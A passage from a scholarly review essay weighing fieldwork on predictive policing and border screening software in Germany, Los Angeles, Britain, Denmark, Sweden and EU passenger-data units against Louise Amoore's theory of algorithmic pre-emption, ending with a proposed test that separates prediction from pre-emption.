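Officers who did go to the marked areas said that they drove more slowly, opened the window to listen and looked more closely at people. They did not think they had gained new powers. "We are not allowed to check anyone and everything," one said. But several described looking for people who did not seem to fit the neighbourhood, or for cars with Eastern European number plates. The data PRECOBS takes from burglary reports do not include anyone's ethnicity. Officers brought that suspicion with them, and the alert gave them a reason to look harder, which an audit of the software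 would not have found.

The book is the most thorough of the studies, but its evidence about patrols is weaker. Egbert and Leese watched analysts at work, but for patrols they relied largely on what officers told them. Officers have reason to say that they, and not the computer, are in charge, just as vendors have reason to say the opposite.

### Discretion in Los Angeles and England

The sociologist Sarah Brayne spent two and a half years studying the Los Angeles police and interviewed or observed 75 people. She found more change than Egbert and Leese did. Software sent officers automatic alerts about people and vehicles, and police databases had come to include people who had never had contact with the police. But officers also resisted being tracked, and their union had opposed switching on the locators in patrol cars.

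Brayne also described a points system for choosing whom to watch. It gave five points each for a violent record, a gang affiliation, an arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation, and one point for every contact with the police. A person on probation whom officers had stopped eleven times would score 16, while someone on parole with a violent record and a handgun arrest, but no recent stops, would score 15. The system used past data, some of which recorded only where officers had been looking.

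Andrejevic and colleagues studied two British cases through documents and interviews with managers and frontline staff. The first was a national police unit on domestic extremism. In 2012 it set up a team to search social media before protests for signs of a threat, the likely turnout and the mood of the crowd. The second was the Avon and Somerset force, which began using Qlik Sense, a program for displaying business data, in 2016. By the time of the research, the force had more than 30 Qlik applications, including risk assessments of offenders.

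Staff in both places said that their professional judgement took priority over the model. An Avon and Somerset officer said the software became more useful once colleagues accepted that it "wasn't the be-all-and-end-all but a tool". But frontline staff who acted against the model had to record and explain their decision. Managers also traced gaps in the data to individual officers and held them responsible. Andrejevic and colleagues conclude that the human in the loop may serve mainly to make the model look legitimate and to take the blame when it fails.

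An officer in that position can still disagree, but agreeing is less trouble. The German and Swiss operators could reject an alert without worrying about the consequences. Whether officers merely apply a flag, as Amoore fears, therefore seems to depend a good deal on how their managers treat disagreement, and a police force can change that without changing the software.

### What the Danish and Swedish police call prediction

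Danish police use POL-INTEL, a version of Palantir's platform for combining and searching data. Björn Karlsson and Vasilis Galis trace its history in a chapter of *Critical Perspectives on Predictive Policing* (2025), edited by Galis, Gundhus and Vradis. Karlsson and Galis interviewed ten officials and Palantir staff, collected material between March 2021 and October 2022, and obtained internal police documents.

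The government funded the platform after a terrorist attack in Copenhagen in 2015, and the tender asked for hotspot analysis and deep learning. In 2016 the police told parliament that predictive policing seemed to give good results, for example against burglary. Newspapers then began to report fears of mass surveillance, and in 2017 parliament had to vote on a law that would make the platform legal. From 2018 the police denied that it was predictive. They later told a member of parliament that they did not use it to forecast crime by individuals or in general, but said in the same answer that they might plan patrols around where and when burglaries usually happen.

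Karlsson and Galis conclude that "predictive policing" has no fixed meaning and that police and companies change what it covers to suit the politics of the day. A Palantir employee gave it the widest scope, asking, "all policing is predictive, right?" Officials first oversold the system and then played it down, so both sides of the debate have reason to be wary of their claims. The practice is still not hard to classify, because sending patrols to places with many past burglaries relies on a fairly old-fashioned kind of forecast.

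The Swedish system, STATUS, is simpler still. The whole police force has used it since 2015. It reads police records every day and lets staff search and display them by place, time and unit. Giorgos Mattes, in the same book, draws on interviews with police officers, criminologists and employees of Qlik, the company behind the Avon and Somerset software, and on the private archive of the officer who led the development of STATUS. Mattes calls STATUS a predictive policing system, but he mostly describes a convenient way to count reports.

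### Inside passenger-data units

There is less fieldwork on borders, because few agencies let researchers in. For *Epistemic fusion* (2022), Glouftsios and Leese interviewed 13 people in 2020 and 2021. Nine worked in three of the EU's passenger information units, which screen booking data, and the others worked for Europol, the European Commission and a company that develops screening systems.

Airlines collect booking data to run flights, so the units cannot feed it straight into a security system. Staff have to check the data, convert it and discard what they cannot use. They then combine what the software finds with ordinary investigative knowledge, and adjust the result so that officers elsewhere can act on it. Glouftsios and Leese call this process "epistemic fusion". It makes the flag look less final than it does in Amoore's account, because people add to it after the software produces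 it.

Glouftsios and Leese still accept that the purpose of screening is pre-emptive, and they quote Amoore in support. Their evidence is limited, since two of the three units considered themselves among the most advanced in the EU. The researchers also relied on interviews, documents, webinars and a training course, so they report what staff say they do.

British border managers seem similarly ambivalent. According to *The many lives of border automation* (2019), a 2018 study by Allen and Vollmer found that the managers believed in the promises of border technology but were deeply suspicious of the machines.

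### Tazzioli's objection

Martina Tazzioli, who studies migration, makes a different criticism in *If the border is not a downstream of technology* (2024), a reply to Amoore's 2021 lecture. She agrees that grouping people by inferred attributes can produce new forms of racism, but warns against treating exclusion as a result of technology, when much of it comes from older rules and is often still carried out on paper.

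Her best example is Greece, which in June 2021 declared Turkey a safe country for asylum seekers from Afghanistan, Bangladesh, Pakistan, Somalia and Syria. Greek authorities could then refuse to consider claims from people of those nationalities who had travelled through Turkey. A few years earlier, European governments had treated Syrians as the model of a genuine refugee. Greece blocked many people's claims using only a government decision and a list of nationalities.

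Like the structural critics, Tazzioli argues that attention to biased algorithms has distracted critics from borders themselves, including how borders keep some migrants in exploited work.

Amoore partly defends her account by denying that it describes cause and effect, but Tazzioli's examples still make it harder to know how much the deep border explains. One test is whether a refusal would have happened without the model. The refusals in Greece clearly would have, but a visa applicant whom a learned score moved from one queue to another might otherwise have been accepted. Tazzioli's reply is a short theoretical comment and does not measure how many refusals depended on a model.

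### A test for prediction and pre-emption

Several disputes become clearer once they are about particular rules. Mareile Kaufmann, working with Egbert and Leese, found that predictive policing comes in several styles, which differ in their theory of crime, their data and their targets. Asking whether "predictive policing" is pre-emptive is therefore too broad. It is better to ask two things about each rule:

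1. Does the agency have a record of how often the harm followed this pattern in the past?
2. Would the agency drop the rule if that record turned out to be poor?

If both answers are yes, the rule is an ordinary prediction, even if a weak one. If the combination of details has no record of harm and the agency acts on it because someone can imagine the harm, the agency is acting on a possibility, which is what Amoore and Massumi mean by pre-emption.

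Burglary forecasting easily passes this test. A developer told Egbert and Leese that the software could report what share of an area's burglaries were near repeats, and gave 45 per cent as an example. If that share fell to almost nothing, the program would have no basis for an alert.

Police often cannot tell from the results whether a counter-terrorism rule works. The profile they ran during the 2012 Olympics matched 27 people. If none of them was planning an attack, police would learn almost nothing about whether to keep the profile. If one in ten people who fit it were a terrorist, there would still be about a 6 per cent chance of finding none among 27 (0.9²⁷ ≈ 0.06). If one in a hundred were, the chance would be about 76 per cent. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with reasonable confidence, police would need about 30,000 matches without a single terrorist.

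| System | Record behind the flag | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| PRECOBS and PredPol | Reported burglaries and their repeats | Prediction |
| Danish patrol planning | Times and places of past burglaries | Prediction |
| Tickets bought with stolen cards | Couriers already caught, and a known reason for the pattern | Prediction |
| Chicago's list | Past arrests and shootings | Prediction, though nearly always wrong about who would be killed |
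| Semaphore's smuggling rules | Staff experience, then the results of searches | Mostly prediction |
| British visa tool | Overstays, but also the department's own refusals | Partly a prediction of what officials would do |
| Semaphore's rule on British citizens of Pakistani origin | The London bombings, carried out by a few people | Possibility |
| Anomaly detection for terrorism | None, since being unusual is enough | Possibility |
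| German booking patterns and Border Patrol's routes | Unpublished | Unknown |

Most of the systems that fieldworkers have observed are near the top of the table, which is a reason to trust the sceptics about policing. But it also limits how far the fieldworkers' findings apply. Their published accounts do not describe anyone watching analysts write counter-terrorism rules, and the theory of pre-emption is most likely to be right about that work.

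A traveller's rating can also reverse. The traveller at (2.8, 2.8) was rated high risk only because twenty strangers joined a group, so the new rating wasn't based on any new record of harm. An agency could guard against this by remeasuring the group's hit rate after each update.

Poor record-keeping, such as John Vine found in e-Borders, has the same effect. An agency that never learns what its officers found is acting on possibilities, even if nobody intended it to and the harm is as common as drug smuggling.

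Amoore could object that the test matters little to the people officers stop, most of whom have done nothing wrong whether or not the rule passes it. That is true, but if a rule has a recorded success rate, those people, a court or a regulator can ask for it and argue that it is too low. They cannot do this with a rule that was never expected to have a success rate.

### Amoore's reply

Amoore's main answer to the sceptics, in *The deep border*, is that even failed systems have lasting effects. She is less interested in what the algorithms do than in how they change the way a society understands its problems. On this view, the findings that patrols ignored the alerts and that a Danish platform turned out to be mostly a search tool do not count against her account.

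Some of the fieldwork supports Amoore, because it shows software changing police work whether or not its forecasts are accurate. Egbert and Leese describe burglary software as simple, yet they expect it to last and spread because it has persuaded police forces that they need better databases, staff trained in data and laws that let them share more data. In Avon and Somerset, the software changed how managers allocated work and whom they blamed for mistakes, whatever officers thought of its forecasts.

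But these effects come mostly from counting and management, while Amoore's claim is about a way of thinking in which officials act on what they can infer, without needing a record of harm. The studies give little sign of that thinking spreading from one system to the next. PredPol's makers said in 2021, after renaming the company, that "predictive" did not accurately describe their business. They described their work as assessing risk from the type, place and time of past crimes. The software had always done this, and it is ordinary prediction.

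Her reply holds only if a force that gets used to forecasting burglaries then begins to act on patterns with no history of harm. Denmark seems to have moved in the opposite direction. The government bought POL-INTEL to find terrorists before they attacked, and the police now describe using their data to send patrols where there have been burglaries.
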